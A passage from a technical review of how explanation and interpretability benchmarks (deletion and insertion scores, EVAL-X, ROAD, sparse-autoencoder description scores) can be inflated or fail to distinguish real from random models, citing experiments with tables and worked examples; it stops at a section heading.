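| Images and method | Max-sensitivity, before and after | Infidelity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86, 0.23 | 4.12, 1.84 |
| MNIST, Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication | 0.77, 0.22 | 2.75, 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15, 1.15 | 15.99, 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16, 0.59 | 0.25, 0.24 |

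On ImageNet, smoothing made the explanations much more stable but hardly more accurate. Yeh and colleagues also widened the neighbourhood step by step on MNIST. Sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. This fits the review in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), which cites evidence that averaging explanations over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness. The review treats the theorem as an exception under certain assumptions.

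Even the gain in stability depends on how stability is measured. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) compared how features ranked before and after an attack on the explanation, and found that smoothing did not always help. Yeh and colleagues had instead measured the distance between maps. For example, the two-pixel maps (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) are only 0.06 apart, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart, yet the ranking of the pixels is reversed in both pairs.

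Smoothing can also lower standard faithfulness scores. In *Is your explanation stable?*, Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) computed explanations for ten noisy copies of each image, discarded the extreme values at each pixel and averaged the rest. They tested this on 1,000 images with Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that uses no gradients; RISE, which covers random parts of the image; and IGOS, which searches for a small region that determines the prediction. The scores are insertion minus deletion, so higher is better. The last two columns show scores for the same maps on noisy versions of the images.

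| Method | Original map | Smoothed map | Original map, noisy images | Smoothed map, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.466 | 0.433 | 0.539 | 0.864 |
| RISE | 0.401 | 0.374 | 0.378 | 0.846 |
| IGOS | 0.236 | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.281 |

On clean images, smoothing slightly lowered the scores of Score-CAM and RISE. Gan and colleagues suggest that the original maps overfit features that disappear when the image changes a little. A simpler reading is that each map did best on the kind of image it was computed from. The exact size of the gains on noisy images is uncertain, because computing the score means dividing by the network's class score for the noisy image, which can be very small.

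### When a blur is denoising

A blur can make a map more accurate for one purpose and less accurate for another. The linear model $f(x)=3x_1-x_2$ has the exact gradient (3, −1), and averaging the two values gives (1, 1). If both features increase by 1, the output rises by 2, as the blurred map predicts. If only the first feature increases by 1, the output rises by 3, but the blurred map predicts 1.

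Blurring is therefore denoising if the reader wants the net effect of regions about as large as the filter and variation within them is irrelevant to the question. The attributions must also be signed and include all important constant terms. Integrated Gradients on the image grids meets these conditions fairly well, because the question is which of four large photographs supports a class. The evidence is weaker for gradient times input on networks with batch normalization.

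The same blur improves only the score if the reader needs finer detail than the benchmark measures. Suppose a network relies on a watermark 10 pixels wide, with an attribution of 1 at each pixel, and the photograph also has a broad area with an attribution of 0.05. A 129-pixel filter reduces the watermark to less than 0.02 but leaves the middle of the broad area near 0.05, so the watermark now ranks below it. This would not lower the score on the grid test as long as both were in the right photograph.

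Researchers who blur their maps should therefore base the filter width on the size of the regions they are asking about. Siegel and colleagues smoothed their brain maps to reduce the penalty for near misses, but that reason alone would not meet this standard. A near miss may be an error in the map or a correct sign that the network uses neighbouring tissue, and blurring makes the two harder to tell apart.

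## Scores that depend on how inputs are removed

Squaring or blurring a map can raise its score, but deletion-type scores can also rise with no change to the map, because they measure how the network reacts to inputs with parts missing. These inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike the training data, and training puts almost no constraint on what the network does with them. ROAR retrains the network for this reason, but most deletion-type tests don't.

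### Higher scores for unchanged explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, used this freedom to raise comprehensiveness and sufficiency without improving any explanation. They put a wrapper around an ordinary text classifier. A second network inside the wrapper, the case detector, decides what kind of text has arrived:

- If the text is an ordinary document, the original classifier answers. Its predictions and the highlighted words stay the same.
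- If the text consists only of highlighted words, the wrapper reports a confidence of 1 in the class that the classifier predicted for the full document.
- If the highlighted words are missing, the wrapper reports a confidence of 0 in that class.

The detector has to guess the predicted class from the partial text, so with two classes it chooses among five cases. If it never makes a mistake and the classifier's confidence in the full text is $c$, the scores are

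$$\text{Comprehensiveness}=c-0=c,\qquad \text{Sufficiency}=c-1 .$$

These are the best possible values for that $c$. In the earlier film review example, where the confidence was 0.95, the wrapper would raise comprehensiveness from 0.55 to 0.95 and lower sufficiency from 0.05 to −0.05. The scores would be the same if the highlighted word were "the" instead of "superb".

Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on the datasets in ERASER. Movies contains film reviews, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. The classifier and the detector were both BERT models, and each explanation was the top 10% of the words. The table shows the scores without and with the wrapper. Lower sufficiency is better here, although Hsia and colleagues report it with the opposite sign. Attention uses the weights with which the network combines words, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's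 outputs on altered copies of the text.

| Highlighting | Movies, comprehensiveness | Movies, sufficiency | BoolQ, comprehensiveness | BoolQ, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18, 0.89 | 0.11, 0.09 | 0.05, 0.59 | 0.01, −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26, 0.83 | 0.08, 0.09 | 0.03, 0.73 | 0.00, −0.25 |
| LIME | 0.38, 0.82 | 0.01, 0.00 | 0.09, 0.73 | −0.08, −0.26 |
| Random words | 0.01, 0.65 | 0.06, −0.12 | 0.01, 0.65 | 0.06, −0.12 |

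The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 92.4 on Movies and 58.4 on BoolQ. With the wrapper, random words scored higher on comprehensiveness than any real method did without it. The random-word results are identical for the two datasets, so one set may be a copying error. On Movies, the wrapper also reversed the ranking of the three real methods. Sufficiency hardly changed on Movies because the classifier was already 85.8% confident, on average, when given only the highlighted words. It was 77.7% confident without them, which left far more room for comprehensiveness to rise.

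The wrapped model's confidence collapses when the highlighted words are missing because the detector detects damaged text. The scores describe this collapse correctly, but it has nothing to do with how the model classifies an intact review, which is what the explanation is supposed to be about. Few people would build such a wrapper except to cheat, but ordinary classifiers also differ in how they react to damaged text, and this may be the only reason one model's explanations score higher than another's.

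### Passing EVAL-X with a word list

One remedy is to score explanations with a model trained on masked text. EVAL-X, a test from 2021, trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts with their true labels, then measures its accuracy when it sees only the highlighted words. The test is meant to catch explanations that encode the label instead of showing evidence for it. For example, if one network selects the words and another classifies them, training can lead the first to select a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The second network then classifies perfectly, but the evaluator should be unable to predict the label from the punctuation alone.

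Hsia and colleagues passed this test with a word list. For each class, they counted how often each word appeared in that class's training reviews compared with the others. They then highlighted the words in each review that were most typical of the label the classifier predicted. The classifier was 92.5% accurate. The evaluator was 61.5% accurate with one highlighted word, 83.7% with 10 and 92.4% with 100. They counted a drop of more than 10% as detection, so explanations of 10 or more words went undetected, though only narrowly at 10 words.

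The highlighted words explain the classifier poorly, even though they may well be good evidence that a review is positive, because the method uses only the classifier's predicted label. With two classes, that label carries at most one bit of information about the model for each review. EVAL-X tests whether the words support the label, so a method can pass without using any information about how the classifier reached it.

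A second method queries the evaluator and highlights any single word that makes it give the desired label. The evaluator's accuracy then matches the classifier's exactly. To do this without access to the evaluator, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of it and combined their votes. This version needed more words, but with 100 highlighted words the real evaluator's accuracy was 91.0%.

### When the shape of the gap reveals the class

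Retraining on altered images, as ROAR does, has a related problem, because the new network can learn from the alterations. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map ranks the object's pixels highest, so ROAR paints over the object. The new network can then answer perfectly from the position of the paint. Its accuracy does not fall, so the good map gets a bad score.

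To separate the two sources of information, let $C$ be the class, $B$ the mask that marks which pixels are missing, and $X'$ the image after filling. The information about the class in $X'$ and $B$ together splits up in two ways, as in the proof of the data processing inequality, and rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{I(X';C)}_{\text{result of the test}}=\underbrace{I(X';C\mid B)}_{\text{remaining pixels}}+\underbrace{I(B;C)}_{\text{shape of the gap}}-\underbrace{I(B;C\mid X')}_{\text{correction}} .$$

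The test should measure only the first term on the right. The last term is what someone who already has the filled image could still learn about the class from the mask. If the filler is a fixed colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so this term is zero and the shape's information about the class counts in full. In the left-or-right example with a fixed colour, the remaining pixels contribute nothing and the shape contributes one bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy. If the filler blended in so well that nobody could find the gap, the last term would also be one bit and the total would correctly be zero.

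Rong and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, by training a ResNet-18 on the masks without any pixel values. With masks from Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy inputs, its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. When removed pixels were filled with the average colour, another small network could tell them from the original ones with almost no errors.

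Because the leak raises accuracy, it hurts a method's rank when the most important pixels are removed first, where low accuracy is better, and helps when the least important are removed first, where high accuracy is better. With the fixed colour, the noise-averaged version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of four variants under the first order and the best under the second.

Rong and colleagues' remedy makes the gap hard to find. They estimate each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If neighbours are missing too, their equations are solved together. A little random noise hides the regularity. The rank correlations between different versions of the test, across eight attribution methods, rose sharply:

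| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now made little difference, so ROAD (remove and debias) leaves it out. Evaluating one explanation method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

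Two tests can agree and both be wrong. Rong and colleagues add that perfect agreement may not even be desirable, because a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. The new filler may also be biased. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging restores much of an isolated missing pixel but little of the middle of a large gap. ROAD should therefore favour maps whose top pixels lie close together, such as blurred ones.

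### Black, grey, noise or a blur

Even without retraining, the filler can decide which map is best. Take the model $f=4x_1+x_2$ and two pixels with brightness 0.3 and 0.9, so that the output is 2.1. A deletion test replaces one pixel and then the other, and a lower average output is better:

| Filler | Outputs if pixel 1 goes first | Average | Outputs if pixel 2 goes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
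| Black (0) | 0.9, 0 | 0.45 | 1.2, 0 | 0.60 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 2.9, 2.5 | 2.70 | 1.7, 2.5 | 2.10 |

Integrated Gradients scores best on the first test with a black baseline, which gives (1.2, 0.9), and best on the second with a grey baseline, which gives (−0.8, 0.4). Both maps are exact, but they compare the picture with different baselines. A deletion score therefore favours methods that replace missing pixels the same way the deletion test does.

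*Back to the Baseline* proves that, for all linear models, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion (one feature at a time) are optimal when the filler is zero. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixels, the best order depends only on the model's weights. Because this noise brightens pixels on average, that order can differ from the plain gradient's, which the paper concludes is optimal. In the model above, adding noise to pixel 1 first raises the average output to 4.1, while adding it to pixel 2 first raises it only to 2.6, so the best order is the reverse of the gradient's. The paper's main point still holds, because the filler still determines which map scores best.

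*Back to the Baseline* tested 11 fillers on a ResNet-50, including plain colours, noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. The deletion ranking of the attribution methods changed greatly from one filler to another. The insertion ranking looked much more stable on 14,000 explanations, but only because insertion mostly rewards whichever method most quickly makes the image resemble the training data. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of filler, and on average 80% of the score came from images far from the training data, as measured by the network's internal activations. A 2024 study had proposed subtracting deletion from insertion as a fix, but the resulting rankings also depended on the filler.

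The more common fillers may cause less trouble. *Learn to Rank* reports ten deletion scores on a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of square patches) for each of three fillers: black, the average colour and a blurred copy. The three rankings are identical except that two neighbouring methods swap places. The scores still depend on the filler, though. Lower scores are better, and the method TIS beat Bidirectional Attention with every filler, but TIS scored 0.173 with the blur while Bidirectional Attention scored 0.136 with black. Comparing scores from papers that used different fillers could therefore reverse the order.

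A good filler would remove information and still leave the image looking normal to the network. *Back to the Baseline* found that the fillers that removed the most information also produced the strangest images. Painting in realistic content with a generative model does not solve this problem. If a network recognizes huskies by the snow around them and a map correctly ranks the snow first, the generative model will replace the snow with more snow, and the network's confidence will not fall.

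The paper proposes a filler made for each network. It starts with the typical strength $r$ of each spatial frequency in real photographs and adjusts only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the patterns fall:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_{\varphi}\,\big\|h\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns frequencies back into an image, and $h$ gives the activations just before the final layer. If an image makes all these activations zero, the final layer has no information for choosing a class. This filler removed more information than the standard ones while staying closer to the training data. But the search may not find the best image, and a better trade-off between these two goals does not yet show that the filler ranks attribution methods more accurately.

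### Training an explainer on the score

If deletion and insertion measure faithfulness, it makes sense to optimize them directly. *Learn to Rank* does this with an explainer called AHA (Amortized Hybrid Attribution), a second network that takes an image and a class and produces an attribution map. Its training loss is the deletion score minus the insertion score. The main difficulty is that sorting has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in an attribution usually leaves the order of the pixels unchanged. AHA therefore uses a soft sort, in which each image region belongs partly to several ranks.

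On the transformer, AHA's scores averaged over the three fillers were 0.138 for deletion and 0.611 for insertion, compared with 0.142 and 0.638 for TIS, the best competitor overall. AHA took 0.016 seconds per map, while TIS took 1.2 seconds. Three further training steps on the image being explained improved AHA's scores to 0.12 and 0.65, both better than TIS's.

Despite their criticism, Hsia and colleagues defend this kind of work in principle. They argue that a benchmark exists to inspire efforts to optimize it, and that lowering the error rate on ImageNet required real advances. AHA is also not cosmetic, because it runs the classifier on altered images throughout training.

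The objection to training an explainer on a score is that it also fits the score's flaws. *Learn to Rank* acknowledges that an explainer trained on single pixels could exploit fine patterns that happen to confuse the classifier. To prevent this, AHA ranks whole regions during training, varies their size and position at random, and penalizes isolated peaks. These measures can't remove the dependence on the filler that replaces removed inputs, which the paper lists as a limitation.

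Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that the review "superb, wonderful and never dull" is positive. Sufficiency favours "superb" as the explanation, because that word alone gives 90% confidence, while "never" alone gives 50%. Comprehensiveness favours "never", because removing it lowers the confidence to 60%, while removing "superb" leaves it at 90% because "wonderful" is still there. Combining scores, as the DeepFaith method does with ten, still requires deciding how much each should count.

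A score that played no part in training can help to decide whether a gain is real. *Learn to Rank* reports ROAD for the same 5,000 images on which it compares AHA with MDA (Metric-Driven Attributions), which optimizes a separate map for each image. Higher is better in both columns:

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD |
|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 |

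The first column uses the fillers from MDA's own evaluation. MDA beats TIS there but loses to it on ROAD, which suggests that part of MDA's advantage came from fitting the score. AHA stays narrowly ahead.

Another result in the paper suggests that these scores may carry little information about a particular network. AHA trained for one transformer and applied to another scored 0.650 for insertion minus deletion, on images that the network classified correctly. That was below the 0.715 for an explainer trained on the right network, but above the 0.624 for MDA maps optimized for that network. *Learn to Rank* offers the reasonable explanation that accurate networks tend to rely on similar parts of objects. But any map that outlines the object well may also score highly. Scoring an outline from a segmentation program, which does not use the classifier, would help distinguish between these explanations.

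The most direct evidence comes from a network with a known quirk. The researchers added a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and trained the classifier further until it recognized all sunglasses photographs with the circle. AHA, trained on the original classifier, at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses because it doesn't run the classifier when it produces a map. For the same reason, randomizing the classifier's weights would leave the map unchanged. After up to five further training steps on the altered classifier, AHA highlighted the circle instead. So optimizing the score can reveal what a network relies on, at least in the example shown. A larger test would count how often this happens across many planted quirks.

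### Explanations that are only a code

Some networks produce their own explanations, and training can turn those explanations into a code, like the commas and full stops that EVAL-X was meant to catch. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them*, studied this in graph neural networks, which classify sets of connected points (nodes), such as the atoms of a molecule. In a self-explainable version, one part of the network selects a few nodes as the explanation, and a second part predicts the class from them.

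In Azzolin and colleagues' simplest example, every graph has some red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node. The task is to say whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The first part of the network can count the colours and select the violet node if there are more blue nodes, and the green node if there aren't. The second part reads the answer from the selected node's colour. The network is always right, but its explanation is a node that appears in every graph and has nothing to do with the task. Azzolin and colleagues proved that five existing designs can reach the lowest possible error in this way whenever every graph contains such a fixed node for each class.

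They then deliberately trained networks to do this, for instance by selecting only punctuation in film reviews. Accuracy fell only slightly. For a design called GSAT, it went from 84.0% to 82.6% on the reviews and from 80.6% to 79.6% on molecules. Such explanations can also arise without deliberate training.

Removal tests can fail to detect the trick because removing nodes also changes the counts. In a graph with more red nodes than blue, the network selects the green node as its explanation. A sufficiency test then removes every other node. With zero red and zero blue nodes, blue still doesn't outnumber red, so the network makes the same prediction and selects green again. The explanation therefore looks perfectly sufficient.

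Azzolin and colleagues measured what percentage of the planted explanations each score rejected. These are the results for GSAT:

| Test | Coloured nodes | Handwritten digits | Molecules | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the rest of the graph | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 |
| Erase the explanation | 15 | 38 | 5 | 19 |
| Swap the rest with another graph's | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 |
| EST (the new score) | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 |

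EST keeps the explanation and allows every kind of change to the rest of the graph, so it doesn't depend on one way of removing inputs. It was the most consistent score across the three designs tested, but it still missed between 38% and 52% of the planted explanations on the coloured nodes and the film reviews.

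## Scores for language-model features and activation descriptions

Much current work on language models explains their internal activations instead of rating parts of the input. Some researchers split the activations into features and describe each feature in words. Others have a second language model describe the activations directly. On several common tests of these descriptions, those produced from a random network, or by a program that sees only the text, score about as well as descriptions of the trained model's actual activations.

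### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called the activation vector. Each number is hard to interpret on its own because it usually responds to many unrelated things. One hypothesis is that the model has more features than the vector has numbers, that each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors, and that only a few features are active at a time.

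A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find these directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into feature activations $z_j$, most of them zero. Its decoder adds up the directions $d_j$ of the active features to rebuild the vector:

$$z=\sigma(Wx+b),\qquad \hat x=\sum_j z_j\,d_j+c .$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as a ReLU that sets most values to zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ plus a penalty on the feature activations. Many newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active features instead. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model which represents each token with 2,304 numbers, a typical SAE has 73,728 features, of which perhaps 160 are active at once. Researchers usually report explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average vector.

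### How a description gets its score

There are too many features to inspect by hand, so researchers use language models to describe them and score the descriptions. In a typical procedure, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activated each feature and asked for a short description. They then gave a second copy of the model the description and 100 other passages, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to predict which ones did. The automated interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.50. If the second model correctly identifies 45 of the 50 activating passages and 42 of the 50 others, the score is 0.87.

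This version is called detection. In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature activates, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Purity measures whether the passages that activate the feature most strongly are the ones that express the described concept.

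All four scores measure how well a description matches the texts on which a feature is active. A feature that responds only to the word "papers" is easy to describe, and its description can score almost perfectly even if the network never uses the feature.

### Word features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the logic of the randomization test to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

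- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the model with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping each weight matrix's mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place
- a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time it appeared.

They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens, sampled 100 of its features, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and score the descriptions. For the largest Pythia model, the trained and random versions had overlapping fuzzing scores, while the control stayed near chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, so the score partly distinguished them from the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer transformers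 in 2023.

The control suggests why random networks do well. In every other version, a token has the same embedding each time it appears, even if that embedding is random. Suppose the embedding is a sum of a few feature directions, $x=Dz$. Multiplying it by a layer's random weights $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, which has new directions but the same few active features, so an SAE can still find those features. Heap and colleagues also saw signs in toy experiments that random networks can make activations sparser, and left open which effect matters more.

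The features found in the random networks mostly responded to single words. In layer 24 of one network with redrawn weights, a feature responded to "tasks". In layer 20 of another, a feature responded to "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark. The explainer wrongly described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority.

A wrong description can get a high score. One feature of the trained model responded to "Kre", in names such as Kreber and Kregen. The explainer said it responded to words starting with "Re", often indicating repetition or return, and this description got a fuzzing score of 0.96. A feature in layer 28 responded to part of the company name "Procter & Gamble". Its description, "short sequences of characters", scored 0.71.

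To tell simple features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token $t$. This entropy is zero for a feature that responds only to "tasks", and 2 bits for one that responds equally to four different words. In the trained models it rose with depth, while in the random ones it stayed low.

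High entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, because the control's noisy features had high entropy throughout. But only the trained model had features with both high entropy and a high interpretability score. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that the average score can hide what SAEs learn from training, not that they learn nothing from it. A word feature may even correctly describe a random network, since such a network does keep different words apart. Similarly, edges may be the right explanation of a network with one convolutional layer.

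### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions $d_j$ are random and never change. The encoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and may move, but only while their cosine similarity with the starting direction is at least 0.8.
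- **Frozen encoder:** each feature responds to a fixed random direction in the model's activations. Only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

They trained these versions on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Besides interpretability, they tested the versions on sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing picks the feature that best separates two classes, for example positive and negative reviews, and measures how well that feature alone predicts the class. Causal editing replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model's answers should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes one fact and how well it preserves the others.

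The best baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. On sparse probing the figures were 0.69 and 0.72, and on causal editing 0.73 and 0.72. These figures don't all come from the same baseline, as the results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and one SAE design show:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
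| Ordinary SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the ordinary SAE in every column. The ordinary SAE was significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, across both models and two designs. It never significantly beat the soft-frozen decoder on causal editing.

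The baselines also learn a good deal in the parts that are free to train. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when each feature is active. The encoder determines this, and it trains freely in both decoder baselines. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter control for these two scores. It did worst on single-feature probing, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the ordinary SAE's features averaged 0.90. The interpretability score is thus sensitive to whether the encoder has learned something, but it can't be used to validate the directions $d_j$, because it stays high when they remain close to random. This matters because researchers who use SAEs often treat those directions as the model's own features.

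A soft-frozen direction is also not fully random, because training can turn it up to 37 degrees from its random start (a cosine of 0.8). That turn can give it a cosine of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction that training pushes it towards, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within the allowed range of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out a close match with the true feature, but the direction can still have a substantial cosine with it.

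Their own tests with tighter limits suggest that the lean helps:

| Smallest allowed cosine with the start | Possible cosine with a new direction | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.56 |

The last value is close to the bottom of the scale, because an edit that does nothing leaves the target fact unchanged and preserves all the others, so it should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder had an explained variance of 0 and did no better than guessing on probing, but its causal editing score was still 0.49, against 0.53 for the ordinary SAE. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, ordinary SAEs scored 0.51 and all the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. A near tie at this level mainly shows that the edits hardly worked with any of the methods.

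Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design report all three baselines. Other researchers have begun to use random dictionaries as controls. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning changes which SAE features are active together in a small Qwen model. They detected the change with both the trained SAE and a random dictionary, so the effect is unlikely to be an artifact of the trained SAE, but detecting it did not require the learned features.

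### Good reconstruction without the true features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activation vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known random directions, with an average of 20 active in each vector. They gave the SAEs the right number of features and sparsity, and counted how many of the true directions each SAE found.

When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, matched 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every vector, found 99.9% of them. The task was therefore solvable, and explained variance did not show that the other designs had failed.

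In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions, and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. This is less surprising given that the most common 7 to 9% of features account for 50 to 59% of all feature activity. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data while missing nearly every rare feature, and a safety researcher may be looking for a rare one.

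TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions were again competitive. The true features of a language model may also be correlated, unlike those in this test. But related evidence from real models suggests that reconstruction doesn't determine which features an SAE finds. According to research cited by Chen and colleagues, SAEs trained on identical data share only about 30% of their features.

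### When the scoring procedure changes the result

Even for a fixed SAE, an interpretability score depends on how the researcher produces it. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied four choices for two models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B:

- the collection of text (general web text from two sources, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the ten example passages shown to the explainer, drawn five times from the 100 that activated the feature most
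- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the description (the original or one of three paraphrases).

They compared the resulting variation with the differences between three SAE designs. These are the percentages for Apertus-8B:

| Source of variation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 39 | 46 | 29 | 23 |
| Example passages | 47 | 17 | 8 | 62 |
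| Explainer | 5 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Wording | 5 | 13 | 57 | 5 |
| SAE design | 3 | 15 | 0 | 1 |

Together, the four choices outweighed the SAE design on every score, although on detection the design mattered slightly more than either the explainer or the wording alone. For Pythia-160M, the design accounted for at most 2%.

The SAE design could account for a small share of the variation even if the scores were perfect, because the three designs may produce equally interpretable features. Some of the variation between text collections may also be real, because a feature can have a clear meaning in computer code and none in an encyclopedia. The variation between example passages is harder to justify. One Pythia feature got nearly the same description in all five draws and a detection score of 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

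Averaging over many features did not always remove this noise. The average simulation score for Pythia-160M was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another, while average detection scores stayed between 0.61 and 0.63. A paper that reports simulation scores from a single draw could make the same SAE look reasonably good or very poor. The ten features with the highest detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another only about as much as expected by chance, which matters when researchers use the score to choose features for closer study.

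van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and reporting how well the scores agree. They used the same scorer throughout and studied one layer per model, so they may have missed further sources of variation.

### Rewording and choosing descriptions

Most of these results show that a score is weak, but they do not involve a cosmetic transformation. Randomizing the network changes what is being explained, freezing a decoder produces a different SAE, and drawing new passages adds information about when the feature is active.

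Rewording a finished description is strictly cosmetic. The language model that writes the paraphrase sees only the description and never the network under study. A good score should barely change as long as the meaning stays the same. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

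$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}} .$$

Across the four wordings, this share was 0.82 for detection on Pythia-160M and 0.93 on Apertus-8B. For fuzzing it was 0.24 and 0.27, so about three quarters of the variation came from changes that should not matter. Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them, which may have made the scores look more stable than they would be with a different scorer.

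On average, the paraphrases scored slightly worse than the originals on simulation and about the same on fuzzing. But trying several wordings and keeping the best does raise scores. On Pythia-160M, fuzzing scores averaged about 0.56 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the variation between wordings is roughly normal, keeping the best of four would add about 0.08 and more than double the average distance from chance. On detection, the gain would be about 0.05. As with the choice among blur widths, this selection can add a little information about the network, at most 2 bits per feature.

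Choosing among descriptions with different meanings can be a real improvement. Heap and colleagues describe a 2024 method in which Choi and colleagues generated several descriptions of each neuron from different sets of examples, then trained a new explainer on the highest-scoring ones. The highest-scoring description may fit the neuron better, and scoring it again on fresh passages would show how much of its advantage was luck. Rescoring isn't enough for paraphrases, because a wording that keeps scoring higher may simply be easier for the scorer to use. A test with people would be needed to show whether it is also easier for human readers.

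Selecting which features to publish has a similar effect, because a page of well-chosen examples can look convincing for almost any SAE. Korznikov and colleagues randomly chose 200 features from each version and looked through the best of them. Even the frozen versions had some features with appealing descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

### Activation descriptions that only reveal the text

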